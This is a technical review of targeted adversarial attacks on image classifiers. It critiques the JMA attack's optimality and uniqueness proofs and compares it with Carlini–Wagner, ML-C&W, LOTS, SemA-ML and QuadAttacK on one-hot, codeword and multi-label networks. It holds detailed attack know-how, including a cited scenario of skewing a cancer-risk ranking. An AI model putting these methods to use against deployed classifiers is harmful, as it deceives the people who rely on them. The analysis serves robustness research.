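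The difference in speed is probably exaggerated, because Carlini and Wagner's attack did far worse on GTSRB than elsewhere. It reached only 82% success after half an hour, and its success rate was still rising between 2,000 and 5,000 iterations. In Carlini and Wagner's own experiments, it never failed and never took more than a few minutes. Paniagua and colleagues got at least 99% success in 30 steps with essentially the same loss. Poor settings are a more likely cause of the GTSRB result than the traffic signs. Carlini and Wagner also decline to publish exact running times, because they think such comparisons are misleading when one program attacks hundreds of images in parallel and another doesn't.

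### Is JMA nearly optimal?

The title of the JMA paper calls its adversarial examples "nearly optimal". The abstract makes the narrower claim that JMA optimally solves a linearised version of the problem, and the derivation supports this. But the GTSRB results count against the title, because Carlini and Wagner's attack found perturbations that were shorter on average by a factor of at least 1.4. Better settings for that attack could only make its perturbations shorter still.

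The two averages may cover somewhat different images, since each attack failed on nearly a fifth of the images it was tried on. If both attacks ran on the same 200 images, both succeeded on at least 126 of them, out of a little over 160 successes each. The images on which only JMA succeeded may have needed larger changes, which would explain part of the gap. An image-by-image comparison would show how much.

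Tondi and colleagues instead attribute the larger distortion to the fact that JMA tends to change all the output scores, while Carlini and Wagner's attack mainly raises the target's. This can't be the whole reason. JMA's quadratic programme searches the whole target region, including the points where only the target's score changes, for the point that needs the smallest perturbation. If the linearisation were accurate, no other method could find a smaller one. The extra distortion must come from the difference between the linearised network and the real one, and from how JMA handles that difference.

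That difference was substantial. On GTSRB with ε = 0.05, successful attacks took an average of about 45 short steps before the final one. Like DeepFool, JMA measures each new perturbation from the current image, and nothing keeps the total change small. Croce and Hein write that DeepFool's scheme typically goes "further than necessary". JMA's final binary search doesn't correct this, because it shortens only the last step.

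The algorithm as published can also overshoot. If one of the short steps crosses into the target region, the next round starts from an image that the classifier already assigns to t. The best δ is then zero, so the binary search has nothing to shorten, and the attack can keep almost a whole step of unnecessary change.

Both faults should get worse with longer steps, and the reported distortion does rise with ε. On GTSRB, part of the rise could come from the higher success rate, which brings harder images into the average. That cannot explain the rise on the 2,000-class network, where JMA succeeded on 99% to 100% of images at every setting, yet distortion rose elevenfold, from 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, as ε went from 0.1 to 1. Most of these perturbations were therefore far from the smallest possible. Tondi and colleagues tried no smaller step and no rival attack on this network, so even the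 lowest figure may not be close to the minimum.

One remedy would be to measure each new perturbation from the original image x₀ instead of the current image x. The constraints would stay the same, and the only change to the dual problem would be to add AJ(x − x₀) to b. Croce and Hein's FAB attack includes a similar correction, but for one rival at a time. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) suggests another approach, in which the attack reaches the decision boundary quickly and then moves along it to reduce the distortion. JMA could serve as the first stage of such an attack. It takes 7 seconds per image, which would leave plenty of time for the second stage.

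## When is there exactly one best target?

In every round, JMA solves a linearised problem, which is to minimise ½dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d subject to Ad ≤ b. Tondi and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that this problem has a unique solution. Their proof derives a formula for the solution from the dual problem but doesn't show that the solution is unique. The claim is still correct, and the missing argument is short.

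### Why two answers cannot tie

Write q(d) for dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d, the squared length of the shortest perturbation that changes the logits by d. Suppose that two different displacements, d and d′, both reach the target region at the lowest possible cost. Their midpoint also lies in the region, because every constraint is a linear inequality, and if two vectors satisfy a linear inequality, so does their average. The midpoint costs

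q((d + d′)/2) = ½q(d) + ½q(d′) − ¼q(d − d′).

The last term is positive because d and d′ differ, so the midpoint has a lower cost than either of them. That contradicts the assumption that both had the lowest cost, so there is at most one solution. If the region isn't empty, there is also at least one. The cost grows without limit as d gets longer, so we only need to search a bounded part of the region, and a continuous function always reaches its minimum on a closed and bounded set.

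The argument needs the region to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Linearisation ensures this. The region must also be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. The constraints Ad ≤ b satisfy this because they allow a tie between the target and a rival. If ties were ruled out, there would be no best perturbation, because the attacker could always shorten any successful perturbation slightly and still be past the boundary.

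Finally, the cost has to be strictly convex, which implies that the midpoint of two different points with equal cost has a lower cost than either. Squared L2 length has this property. For example, the perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have squared length 1, and their midpoint has squared length 0.5.

### What the Jacobian's rank is for

Theorem 1 also assumes that the Jacobian has full row rank. This guarantees that for every d, some perturbation produces it. The attacker can therefore raise only the target's logit until it is the largest, so the region can't be empty. Full row rank also makes JJᵀ invertible.

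Uniqueness needs neither. Substituting d = Jδ turns the task into a problem about the input:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to AJδ ≤ b.

The permitted perturbations again form a closed convex region, and squared length is strictly convex, so by the same argument there is exactly one best δ whenever any δ meets the constraints. In the blocked-boundary example, (1/3, 4/3) is the only nearest point even though JJᵀ has no inverse.

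Without full rank, there may be no solution. If C's logit is always 1 less than the average of A's and B's logits, it can never exceed both, so no perturbation can make the classifier answer C.

In proving the formula for the shortest δ, Tondi and colleagues mistakenly call JᵀJ positive definite, which would mean that every non-zero perturbation changes the output. That is impossible when a network has fewer outputs than inputs. With 1,000 logits and 150,528 input numbers, the perturbations that leave every logit unchanged (to first order) form a space of at least 149,528 dimensions. The formula is still right because it selects the shortest of the many solutions of Jδ = d, and only one is shortest.

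Softmax probabilities never satisfy the rank condition. They always sum to one, so any change in the input changes them by amounts that sum to zero. The rows of the Jacobian therefore sum to zero, and JJᵀ has no inverse for any image. Tondi and colleagues write their derivation for the network's output in general and mention logits as an alternative, but they use logits in all their experiments. The rank problem with softmax is a good reason to use logits, although the Jacobian of the logits can also lack full rank.

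In their experiments, the Jacobian always had full rank when the attack took few rounds. After many rounds it occasionally lost full rank, and they report that the attack then failed to find a perturbation. Losing rank can't fully explain the failure, because the formula δ = −JᵀAᵀλ involves no inverse. Either no perturbation in the remaining directions could meet the constraints, or the solver failed numerically. For instance, the solver has to divide by the squared length of ∇f_t − ∇f_i, which is zero if the target and a rival class have the same gradient.

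The multipliers λ can be ambiguous even when the best perturbation is unique. Take logits A = 0, A′ = 0 and C = 2·x₁ + x₂ − 2. The best perturbation from the origin to C is (0.8, 0.4), and the multipliers of A and A′ must add up to 0.4, but they can divide it in any proportion. A solver might return 0.4 and 0, or 0.2 and 0.2. The first answer doesn't mean that only A constrains the perturbation. In a one-hot network whose Jacobian has full row rank, the multipliers are unique too.

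### Ties between classes and ties between pixels

An untargeted attack can have two best answers even on a linear classifier. Suppose the input is a single number x, the logits are A = 0, B = x − 1 and C = −x − 1, and the attack starts at x = 0. Class B begins at x = 1 and class C at x = −1, so both are at distance 1. The untargeted problem therefore has two solutions, although each targeted problem has only one. The argument above fails because the midpoint of the two solutions is the original input, which the classifier still labels A. DeepFool, which moves towards the class with the smallest estimated distance, would have to break the tie arbitrarily, for example by class order.

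Other norms allow ties within a single target class. Suppose the attacker starts at (0, 0) and the target region is x₁ ≥ 1. The smallest L∞ perturbation that reaches the region has size 1, and every (1, x₂) with x₂ between −1 and 1 has that size. With the L1 norm and the region x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, the tied perturbations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and every point on the line between them. The L2 norm has a unique answer in both cases, (1, 0) in the first and (0.5, 0.5) in the second. The ties are possible because the L∞ and L1 norms aren't strictly convex. For example, the points at L∞ distance 1 from the origin form a square, and the edge of the target region can lie along one of its sides.

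On an image, an L∞ tie of this kind arises when some pixel values don't affect the gap between the target and the predicted class. The attacker can change those values by any amount up to the limit without making the perturbation larger. This doesn't affect robustness measurements, because all the tied perturbations have the same size and D_t(x) is still a single number. An attacker who wants a single perturbation can choose the tied one with the smallest L2 norm, which is unique because the tied perturbations form a closed convex set.

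### Regions that are not convex

The decision regions of real networks need not be convex, even with only two hidden units. Let the input again be a single number x. Class A has the constant logit 1, and class B has the logit ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x), which equals x to the right of zero and −3x to the left. The network classifies x as B when x is at least 1 or at most −1/3, so B's region has two separate pieces.

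When an attack on B starts at x = 0.1, the slope there is 1 and the gap is 0.9. The unique solution to the linearised problem is a move of 0.9 to the right, but the nearest point of the region is at −1/3, only 0.43 away. Theorem 1 guarantees that the linearised problem has one solution, but that solution is not necessarily the right one for the network.

From x = 1/3, both pieces are 2/3 away, so this target has two best perturbations. Curved boundaries can produce many more. If B's logit were x₁² + x₂², the boundary with A would be a circle of radius 1, and an attack from its centre would have infinitely many best perturbations, one in every direction.

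If a closed region isn't convex, at least one starting point has more than one nearest point in the region. As Bauschke, Wang and colleagues (2007) recall in *Bregman distances and Chebyshev sets*, Bunt proved in 1932 that a closed set in Euclidean space has exactly one nearest point from every starting point if and only if the set is convex.

Brendel and colleagues ran their untargeted Boundary Attack ten times on the same image, and the runs settled into two minima, with clearly different perturbations of similar size. They take this as a sign that the attack is stable whatever its starting point, but only the size of the perturbation was stable. They don't say whether the two minima belong to the same wrong class. Ten runs could also easily have missed other minima. If each run had a one in ten chance of reaching a third minimum, there would be a 35% chance that all ten missed it.

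### Searching every piece

For some classifiers, the best perturbation can be found with certainty because their regions divide into convex pieces. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) does this for nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the most common label among the k closest training examples. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, and each path through the tree ends in a "leaf" with a label. Both divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided pieces and give every input in a piece the same label.

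Their attack has three steps:

1. List the pieces whose label differs from the current answer.
2. Find the nearest point of each piece, which is a convex problem with one linear constraint per side.
3. Return the nearest of these points.

For a targeted attack, step 1 only needs to keep the pieces with label t. In the two-unit network above, these would be the two intervals of B, at distances 0.9 and 0.43 from x = 0.1.

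Yang and colleagues prove that the result is optimal for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. With the L2 norm, each piece has a single nearest point, so ties can occur only between different pieces. The running time is proportional to the number of pieces, which they also bound.

| Classifier | Pieces, at most | Constraints per piece, at most | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour, n training examples | n | n − 1 | n = 1,000: 1,000 pieces |
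| k nearest neighbours | n choose k | k(n − k) | k = 3: 166 million |
| One tree with L leaves and depth D | L | D | L = 20: 20 |
| T such trees voting together | L to the power T | DT | T = 10: 10 trillion |

The exact attack is therefore practical for one nearest neighbour or one tree, but not for larger k or large forests. Many of the pieces counted for a forest are empty because different trees require answers that contradict each other, but the attack as described still has to check them.

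Knowing the exact minimum also lets us measure how far other attacks exceed it. Yang and colleagues measured the mean L∞ perturbation on 100 correctly classified inputs from each of nine datasets. Against a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, the best of three earlier attacks produced perturbations 1.2 to 2.8 times the minimum, depending on the dataset. On MNIST images of 1 and 7, compressed to 25 numbers each, the best earlier attack averaged 0.161 and the exact attack 0.070. Against a single tree, the best earlier attack produced perturbations up to twice the minimum. All nine datasets have only two classes, so the excess comes from picking the wrong piece, or the wrong point within it, rather than the wrong target class.

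A shortcut recovered nearly all of the difference for the one-nearest-neighbour classifier. It searches only the pieces that contain the closest training examples with another label, and its perturbations were at most about 4% larger than the minimum. On random forests, the same shortcut beat a black-box attack on only five of the nine datasets. The exact attack is too slow to run on random forests, so it is unclear how close either of these attacks came to the minimum.

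Networks of ReLU units also divide the input space into pieces on which they are linear, but 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of active and inactive units, which makes exact methods impractical for large networks. For some networks, however, *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) constructs adversarial perturbations and proves that no smaller ones exist. It uses them to show that retraining a network on adversarial examples increases the distortion an attacker needs.

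### Exact ties are rare

Every non-convex region has ties for the nearest point from some starting points, but an attacker is very unlikely to start from one of them. Paul Erdős proved in the 1940s that, for any closed set in Euclidean space, the starting points with ties have zero total volume. An input drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore has zero probability of being one of them.

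Hajłasz (2020), in *Regularity of the set of points with a non-unique metric projection*, gives a short proof. Let D(x) be the distance from x to the set. Moving x by some length changes D(x) by at most that length, and a standard theorem says that any function with this property has a gradient almost everywhere. Moving straight towards a nearest point p lowers D at the fastest possible rate, so the gradient must point directly away from p. This gives

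p = x − D(x)∇D(x).

A second nearest point would require a second gradient at the same x, and a function can't have two.

The target region of any continuous network is closed if we count tied scores as successes, so the theorem covers real networks without any assumption about convexity, linearity or rank. It does require the L2 norm or a similar one. Durand, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Dual medial axes in finite-dimensional normed spaces*, give a counterexample for L∞ with a set of two points, (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Both are at L∞ distance 3 from (0, 3), because the vertical difference is the larger one. They are also equally distant from every (x, y) with |y| greater than 1 + |x|, so the points with two nearest targets fill whole areas of the plane. Durand, Liang and Zhang also prove that the points with more than one nearest target have zero volume for every norm that is strictly convex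 and smooth away from the origin, which includes every Lp norm with p strictly between 1 and infinity.

Stored images have whole-number pixel values, so the possible images form a finite grid. This grid has zero volume, so the theorem does not rule out ties on it, although there is no obvious reason to expect them there.

### Near-ties still matter

Near-ties matter more in practice than exact ties. In the two-unit network, the best perturbation moves x = 0.33 left by 0.663, but moves x = 0.34 right by 0.660. The distance hardly changes, but the perturbation reverses direction. In general, the distance to a region can't change by more than the input does, but the nearest point can jump to a different part of the region or, in an untargeted attack, to a different class.

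An inexact attack can't reliably rank two nearly tied classes. If one class is at distance 1.00 and another at 1.03, an attack whose perturbations can be 5% too long may rank them either way. Carlini and Wagner's binary search for the weight c showed that errors of this size are common. Such an error barely affects a measurement of robustness, but it can change which class appears nearest. Anyone who reports a nearest class should therefore also report the distance to the second nearest.

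It is hard to say how common near-ties are for real networks, because neither of the two results below gives a figure for a particular network and image. Hajłasz cites a result that, for most closed and bounded sets, the tied starting points are dense, meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to any given point. "Most" has a technical meaning here that doesn't cover the regions of a ReLU network, which have a finite number of flat sides. By contrast, *Quantitative differentiation and the medial axis* (2022) proves that the places and scales at which a point appears to be tied form a small collection, with a bound that doesn't depend on the set.

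### An error bound close to the boundary

In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) study when a fast approximate attack finds a perturbation provably close to the smallest possible size. For each wrong class i, they compute the gradient of f_y − f_i, the gap between the logits of the correct class y and class i, at the original image. They then follow a straight line in the direction that closes this gap fastest, and use bisection or Newton's method to find the first point where the two logits are equal. The shortest distance to any of these points is their estimate of the untargeted distance. A faster version follows only one line, using the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, but this gap has a kink wherever the highest-scoring wrong class changes.

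The estimate can never be too small, because the line ends at a real point where a wrong class ties with the correct one. Brau and colleagues prove that within some distance σ of the boundary, the overestimate is also bounded. This distance depends on the network's first and second derivatives and is larger when the boundary is flatter. The two-unit network has sharp corners, so it doesn't meet their smoothness conditions, but it shows why such a guarantee can hold only within a limited distance of the boundary. Following the slope to the boundary at x = 1 gives the correct distance from any starting point between 1/3 and 1, but not from x = 0.1.

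Brau and colleagues know of no comparable guarantee for DeepFool on individual images. Their own bound works in both directions, so if an image is within σ of the boundary, its estimated distance also gives a minimum size for any successful attack. When they checked this with several strong attacks, none found a smaller perturbation.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of σ, which comes from experiments. An overestimate would extend the guarantee to images for which it doesn't hold. The guarantee doesn't cover images farther than σ from the boundary, which take the largest perturbations to attack.

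## What changes when an answer is a codeword or a set of labels?

On a one-hot network, a targeted attack can often make good progress by raising only the target's score. In other classifiers, the answer depends on the pattern across all the outputs, so an attack has to control many outputs at once. A change to the image that moves one output toward its intended value may move another away from its own. Tondi and colleagues see these classifiers as the main use for their attack, JMA.

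### Codewords

In a classifier with error-correcting output codes (ECOC), each class k has a codeword c_k, a string of n entries that are each +1 or −1. For an input x, the network produces a vector f(x) of n outputs between −1 and 1. The score of class k is the dot product f(x)·c_k, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

Suppose there are four classes with codewords of length 4, and the outputs are (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, −0.2).

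| Class | Codeword | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | (+1, +1, +1, +1) | 2.2 |
| B | (+1, −1, +1, −1) | 1.0 |
| C | (+1, +1, −1, −1) | 1.2 |
| D | (+1, −1, −1, +1) | −0.8 |

The classifier answers A even though the fourth output has the wrong sign for A. The codes were originally meant to tolerate such errors. Researchers have also proposed them as a defence, reasoning that an answer is harder to change when it depends on many outputs.

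An output vector r = f(x) + d lies in the region of the target t if r·c_t ≥ r·c_i for every other class i. In terms of the displacement d, this is

d·(c_i − c_t) ≤ f(x)·c_t − f(x)·c_i.

Each rival adds one linear inequality, so the problem has the form Ad ≤ b that JMA already solves. The region is convex, and the linearised problem still has exactly one best solution.

In the example, B ties or beats A when r₂ + r₄ ≤ 0, so lowering the second output from 0.8 to just under 0.2 is enough to change the answer from A to B, even though no output changes sign. An attack that tries to give every output the sign in B's codeword does more than it needs to, because it has to push the second output below zero. ML-C&W, an extension of Carlini and Wagner's attack to several labels, works this way. It adds a penalty for every output whose sign disagrees with the target.

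JMA has its own weakness here. The target's region has flat sides in the space of final outputs, but Tondi and colleagues run JMA on the logits, which the network turns into outputs with a function such as tanh. If they apply the same inequalities to the logits, they describe the region only approximately. Suppose the target's codeword differs from a rival's in four positions, and the logits there are 3, −1, −1 and 0, with signs chosen so that positive values favour the target. Their sum is 1, so the target wins. After tanh they become 0.995, −0.762, −0.762 and 0, which sum to about −0.53, so the rival wins.

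### Sets of labels

A multi-label classifier decides for each of n labels whether it applies to the image. A street scene might have "person" and "car" on and all other labels off. A label is on if its probability is above 0.5, or equivalently if its logit is positive. An answer is then a string of n signs, with +1 for on and −1 for off, so 20 labels allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 answers.

Treating each answer as a codeword would give the target 1,048,575 rivals and as many inequalities, but almost all of them are redundant. Let S be the set of labels on which a rival differs from the target. The target is at least level with that rival when

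Σ r_j c_tj ≥ 0, summed over the labels j in S.

If r_j c_tj is at least zero for every single label, then all these sums are at least zero too. The n rivals that differ from the target in just one label therefore settle the matter for all the others, and the conditions shrink to

r_j c_tj ≥ 0 for j = 1, …, n.

Each logit must have the sign that the target requires. For 20 labels, this takes 20 inequalities instead of about a million, and for the 80 labels of MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, 80 instead of about 10²⁴. This reduction works only if the classifier can output every combination of labels. If it excludes some combinations and picks the best match among the rest, the attacker has to compare the target with the permitted combinations, as with codewords.

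The inequalities also cover the labels that should stay as they are, and satisfying them can require a larger perturbation. Suppose the attacker wants to switch on a label with logit −1 and gradient (1, 0), and keep another label on with logit 0.2 and gradient (−1, 1). The perturbation (1, 0) raises the first logit to the threshold of 0 but lowers the second to −0.8. The shortest perturbation that satisfies both conditions is (1, 0.8), which is 28% longer.

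*Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) describes this conflict in attacks that use a loss function. A loss on the target labels alone often changes other labels too, and a second loss that keeps the others fixed conflicts strongly with the first. The paper's attack, SemA-ML, removes from each step the part that would change the loss on the other labels. In the example, it would move in the direction (1, 1) and reach the threshold at (1, 1), with a perturbation of length 1.41. JMA's perturbation is shorter, with length 1.28, because JMA allows the second label to drop as far as its own threshold.

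### Choosing the target vector

The simplest way to choose a target is to take the label vector of another image in the dataset, which guarantees that the combination of labels occurs in real photographs. Such targets tend to be close to the original answer. Most images in VOC2012, a set of 11,530 photographs with 20 object labels, show only one or a few kinds of object. The targets that Tondi and colleagues drew from it differed from the original in 2.18 labels on average.

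Flipping a fixed number of randomly chosen labels gives more control over the difficulty, but the resulting labels describe strange scenes. In one example with ten flips, a photograph of a car has to be classified as containing a person, a cat, a cow, a dog, a sheep, a bike, a chair, a potted plant and a monitor, but no car. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) goes further and compares nine attacks that aim to turn on as many labels as possible.

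Random flips can also produce contradictions. The 81 labels in the NUS-WIDE dataset include "vehicle" and "car", and a car is always a vehicle. The three labels "vehicle", "car" and "bus" allow eight combinations, but only five are consistent. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood, 2022) shows that simple extensions of single-label attacks break such relations, so a defender can detect the attacks by checking predictions against a graph of how the labels relate. The SemA-ML attack therefore expands the attacker's list of target labels to the smallest consistent set that contains it. For example, an attacker who wants to switch off "vehicle" in a photograph of a car has to switch off "car" too.

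An attacker who only wants as many wrong labels as possible can choose the ones that are easiest to flip. In *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, van Thiel studied this problem with a fixed L∞ budget. When a standard gradient attack targeted all 80 labels of an MS-COCO image, 14 of them ended just short of flipping, with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, so the part of the budget used on them was wasted.

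To find out which labels flip easily, van Thiel attacked each label separately on 100 images. In three of four combinations of model and dataset, absent labels with higher probabilities were easier to switch on, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.76. The fourth showed no correlation. That model gave all absent labels very low probabilities, so there was little difference between them. Like the runner-up rule, this measure leaves out how fast each score changes as the image changes, so a label far from its threshold may still be the easiest to flip.

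Targeting only a subset of labels, chosen by how easily each flips and how flipping it affects the others, produced up to 131% more flips than targeting all of them. A loss function that prioritizes the most promising labels produced up to 61% more. Unlike the loss function, the subset method needs a different rule for subset size for each classifier.

### Aiming at the average of real examples

LOTS moves an image's output towards the average output of real examples, so it needs no description of the target region. In their tests, Tondi and colleagues averaged the logits of 20 images with the target label vector, or of 50 images of the target class when the network used codewords. If there were fewer images, they used all of them. The attack took up to 2,000 gradient steps to reduce the squared distance to this average.

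For a multi-label classifier, the average of the example images' logits is always a valid target if the network classifies those images correctly, because the region of logits that gives a particular set of labels is convex. But reaching the average can require a larger change than necessary. If the logit for "person" is 1 in one of two examples and 9 in the other, the LOTS target is 5, although any value above zero would do. LOTS also can't target a combination of labels that has no example images.

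Tondi and colleagues offer another reason for LOTS's poor results. A crowded street and a football match can have the same label, "person", and little else in common, so the average of their logits may not resemble the output for any real image. Images of the same traffic sign look much alike, yet LOTS succeeded for only 40% of the images on traffic signs with codewords, compared with 66% on VOC2012. Varied example images therefore can't be the main reason for its failures on traffic signs.

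### JMA against codewords

In each test, Tondi and colleagues again attacked 200 images with random targets. An attack succeeded only if the answer matched the target exactly, so matching 19 labels out of 20 counted as a failure, as did any run that took more than an hour. On GTSRB, the traffic sign dataset, they used the 32 classes with the most examples and codewords of length 32.

| Attack on GTSRB codewords | Success rate | Distortion (× 10⁻⁴) | Seconds per image |
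|---|---|---|---|
| JMA, ε = 0.1 | 98% | 1.5 | 9 |
| Dedicated ECOC attack | 93% | 1.9 | 2,313 |
| ML-C&W | 78% | 9.7 | 2,973 |
| LOTS | 40% | 1.2 | 98 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 31% | 1.1 | 1,454 |

JMA was about 250 times as fast as the dedicated attack and succeeded more often and with less distortion. The dedicated attack keeps raising whichever output agrees least with the target's codeword. Like ML-C&W, it therefore pushes towards a complete match, which the classifier doesn't require.

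The distortion figures cover only successful attacks, so the low values for LOTS and for Carlini and Wagner's attack may just mean that these attacks succeeded on the easiest images. The one-hour limit also affects the comparison, because ML-C&W averaged nearly 50 minutes per image and probably ran out of time on some images where it would eventually have succeeded.

The results cast doubt on codewords as a defence. With the same settings, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded for 75% of images on the one-hot network and 31% on the codeword network, but JMA's success rate rose from 88% to 98% and its distortion fell. The codewords seem to have obstructed one method of attack without making wrong answers require larger changes to the image. The comparison isn't exact, because the codeword network also has separate branches for its outputs.

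JMA's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10. Tondi and colleagues contrast its 100% success with 49% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the 49% comes from that attack's shortest run. With more steps it reached 99%, at a distortion of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ against 1.1 to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for JMA. The main remaining difference is time, with Carlini and Wagner's attack taking 340 seconds and JMA 3 or less. On MNIST, JMA succeeded on 95% to 100% of images, depending on its step length, while the best rival, LOTS, reached 78%.

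### JMA against sets of labels

On VOC2012, with a network called InceptionV3, ML-C&W was the strongest rival at every level of difficulty.

| Labels to flip, out of 20 | JMA: success, distortion (× 10⁻⁵), seconds | ML-C&W: success, distortion (× 10⁻⁵), seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.18 on average (vectors from the training set) | 100%, 0.26, 15 | 100%, 0.63, 470 |
| 5, at random | 95%, 3.0, 79 | 90%, 2.9, 420 |
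| 10, at random | 88%, 27, 278 | 72%, 3.4, 2,184 |
| All 20 | 26%, 110, 1,677 | 0% |

For the training-set vectors, JMA was about 30 times as fast as ML-C&W, with less than half the distortion. Tondi and colleagues report a speed-up of 64, but that was with a longer step, at which JMA's distortion was higher than ML-C&W's.

With ten flips, JMA succeeded more often than ML-C&W, but its distortion was eight times as high. Tondi and colleagues suggest that the additional images it changed needed larger perturbations, but that can explain only part of the difference. With a shorter step, JMA succeeded about as often as a shorter run of ML-C&W (56% against 57.5%), and its distortion was 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ against 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. On another network, built on the image model CLIP, JMA succeeded for every image with either step, but the longer step raised the distortion almost sixfold. The long step that JMA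 needs for difficult targets therefore adds much unnecessary perturbation, as it did on one-hot networks.

When the target reversed all 20 labels, JMA set 68% of them correctly on average but matched the whole target for only 26% of the images. It needed up to 2,000 rounds to do this and never succeeded with the usual limit of 200.

Tondi and colleagues repeated the ten-flip test on other networks and datasets. With a suitable step length, JMA reached 100% on three more VOC2012 networks, two MS-COCO networks and one NUS-WIDE network. Tondi and colleagues conclude that JMA can change up to half of the labels even as the number of labels grows, but in MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE the test flipped only an eighth of them.

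The results for the competing attacks in these later tests are less trustworthy. On one MS-COCO network, ML-C&W never reached the target, and only 76% to 80% of the labels matched it afterwards. Leaving the image unchanged would match about 87%, since only 10 of the 80 labels have to change, so the attack's settings were probably unsuitable. On two VOC2012 networks, the reported success rates, distortions and numbers of steps for ML-C&W are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. Some of its average times also exceed the one-hour limit, by as much as 51 minutes.

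SemA-ML did badly when the target was made by flipping labels at random, which ignores the consistency the attack is designed to preserve. Tondi and colleagues therefore compared it with JMA on two kinds of consistent target for NUS-WIDE.

| Target | Labels to flip, on average | JMA | SemA-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from the dataset | 4.37 | 100% | 20% |
| All labels off | 2.90 | 100% | 48% |

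JMA's distortion was also lower in both tests, but each attack started with a complete, consistent target. SemA-ML can start from a few labels and find which others have to change with them, and JMA has no such step. An attacker could use SemA-ML's rule to choose the target vector and JMA to reach it.

### One perturbation for many images

In *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025) look for perturbations that flip a chosen set of labels in any image that contains them. Computing one takes a pass through the training data, and each set of labels needs its own. With 25 labels, there are 53,130 sets of five alone.

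They reduce this to one perturbation per label and add up the ones they need, so that

u_Ω = Σ u_i, summed over the labels i in the target set Ω.

During training, Mahmood and Elhamifar combine each label's perturbation with random mixtures of the others, so that it works in their presence and leaves the remaining labels alone. The training time then grows in proportion to the number of labels. This resembles the step from 2ⁿ inequalities to n, except that it isn't exact, because it assumes that the effects of separate perturbations combine well. The sum also has to fit the budget for a single perturbation, so when five perturbations of up to 0.05 per pixel value add up to as much as 0.25, the method cuts the result back to 0.05. Mahmood and Elhamifar report results comparable to those of separately trained perturbations, which took too much computation to train for more than a sample of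 the possible sets.

### Rankings as targets

A target can also be a ranking. Paniagua and colleagues' QuadAttacK is an "ordered top-K" attack, which specifies the K highest-scoring classes and their order. ImageNet has about 10¹⁵ possible ordered lists of five wrong classes. Paniagua and colleagues give the example of a cancer screening tool that rates a patient's risk as "very high". An attacker who wants to delay treatment could aim for the ranking "moderate, low, minimal", which looks more credible to a doctor than a jumbled list.

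For five classes and the target list 2, 3, 1, the conditions on the logits are

f₂ > f₃, f₃ > f₁, f₁ > f₄, f₁ > f₅.

If the target is an ordered list of top classes, the attack must satisfy K_c − 1 inequalities for K_c classes, however long the list is. An ordinary targeted attack has the same number. If the order doesn't matter, each chosen class must score higher than every class that wasn't chosen, which takes 4,975 inequalities for five classes out of 1,000. The region of inputs that meet the target is still larger than for an ordered list, because it contains all 120 orderings of the five classes. *T_kML-AP* (2021) attacks image-annotation systems that return their k highest-scoring labels, and *GSBA^K* (2025) handles unordered lists for both single-label and multi-label classifiers.

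QuadAttacK relies on the fact that the logits are an exact linear function of the features z that enter the last layer, f = Wz + b. If D is the matrix that encodes the inequalities, each step solves

minimise ‖ẑ − z‖₂² subject to D(Wẑ + b) ≥ 0.2,

where z is the current feature vector and ẑ is the one to aim for. The attack then takes one gradient step on the image to reduce a weighted sum of the distance to ẑ and the size of the perturbation. Unlike JMA, QuadAttacK needs no linear approximation to find its target point.

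The next table shows the average success rates on ImageNet with random target lists and 60 steps. The strongest competing method was adversarial distillation, which constructs a probability distribution with the desired ranking and moves the network's output towards it.

| Network | K = 10, best rival | K = 10, QuadAttacK | K = 15, QuadAttacK | K = 20, QuadAttacK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.0% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 25.5% |
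| DenseNet-121 | 51.1% | 99.6% | 98.5% | 91.8% |
| ViT-B | 0% | 84.8% | 70.6% | 59.6% |
| DEiT-S | 5.3% | 97.8% | 93.1% | 75.0% |

No other attack succeeded with 15 or 20 targets. Comparing attacks at an equal number of steps favours QuadAttacK, because each of its steps takes 13 times as long as a step of adversarial distillation on ResNet-50. Adversarial distillation could run nearly 780 steps in the time QuadAttacK takes for 60. But even with 540 steps, spread over nine settings, it reached only 20.2% for K = 10, so the extra time explains little of the gap.

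A long list of targets doesn't need much more perturbation than a single target if the search is thorough. On ResNet-50, ten ordered targets needed a mean L2 perturbation of 5.06 when the search tried one setting for the weight between the two goals, and 1.94 when it tried nine. A single target needed 1.44.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) replaced QuadAttacK with RisingAttacK, which looks for the smallest change to the image itself rather than to its features. Like JMA, it linearises the network at each step and solves a quadratic programme. It first measures the change from the current image, to reach the target region quickly. It then measures the change from the original image, to remove unnecessary perturbation, a stage that JMA lacks. RisingAttacK keeps the calculation manageable by condensing the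 1,000 logits to a shorter list whose length depends only on K. On four networks, it did better than QuadAttacK for lists of up to 30 classes, on a score that combines success rate and perturbation size.

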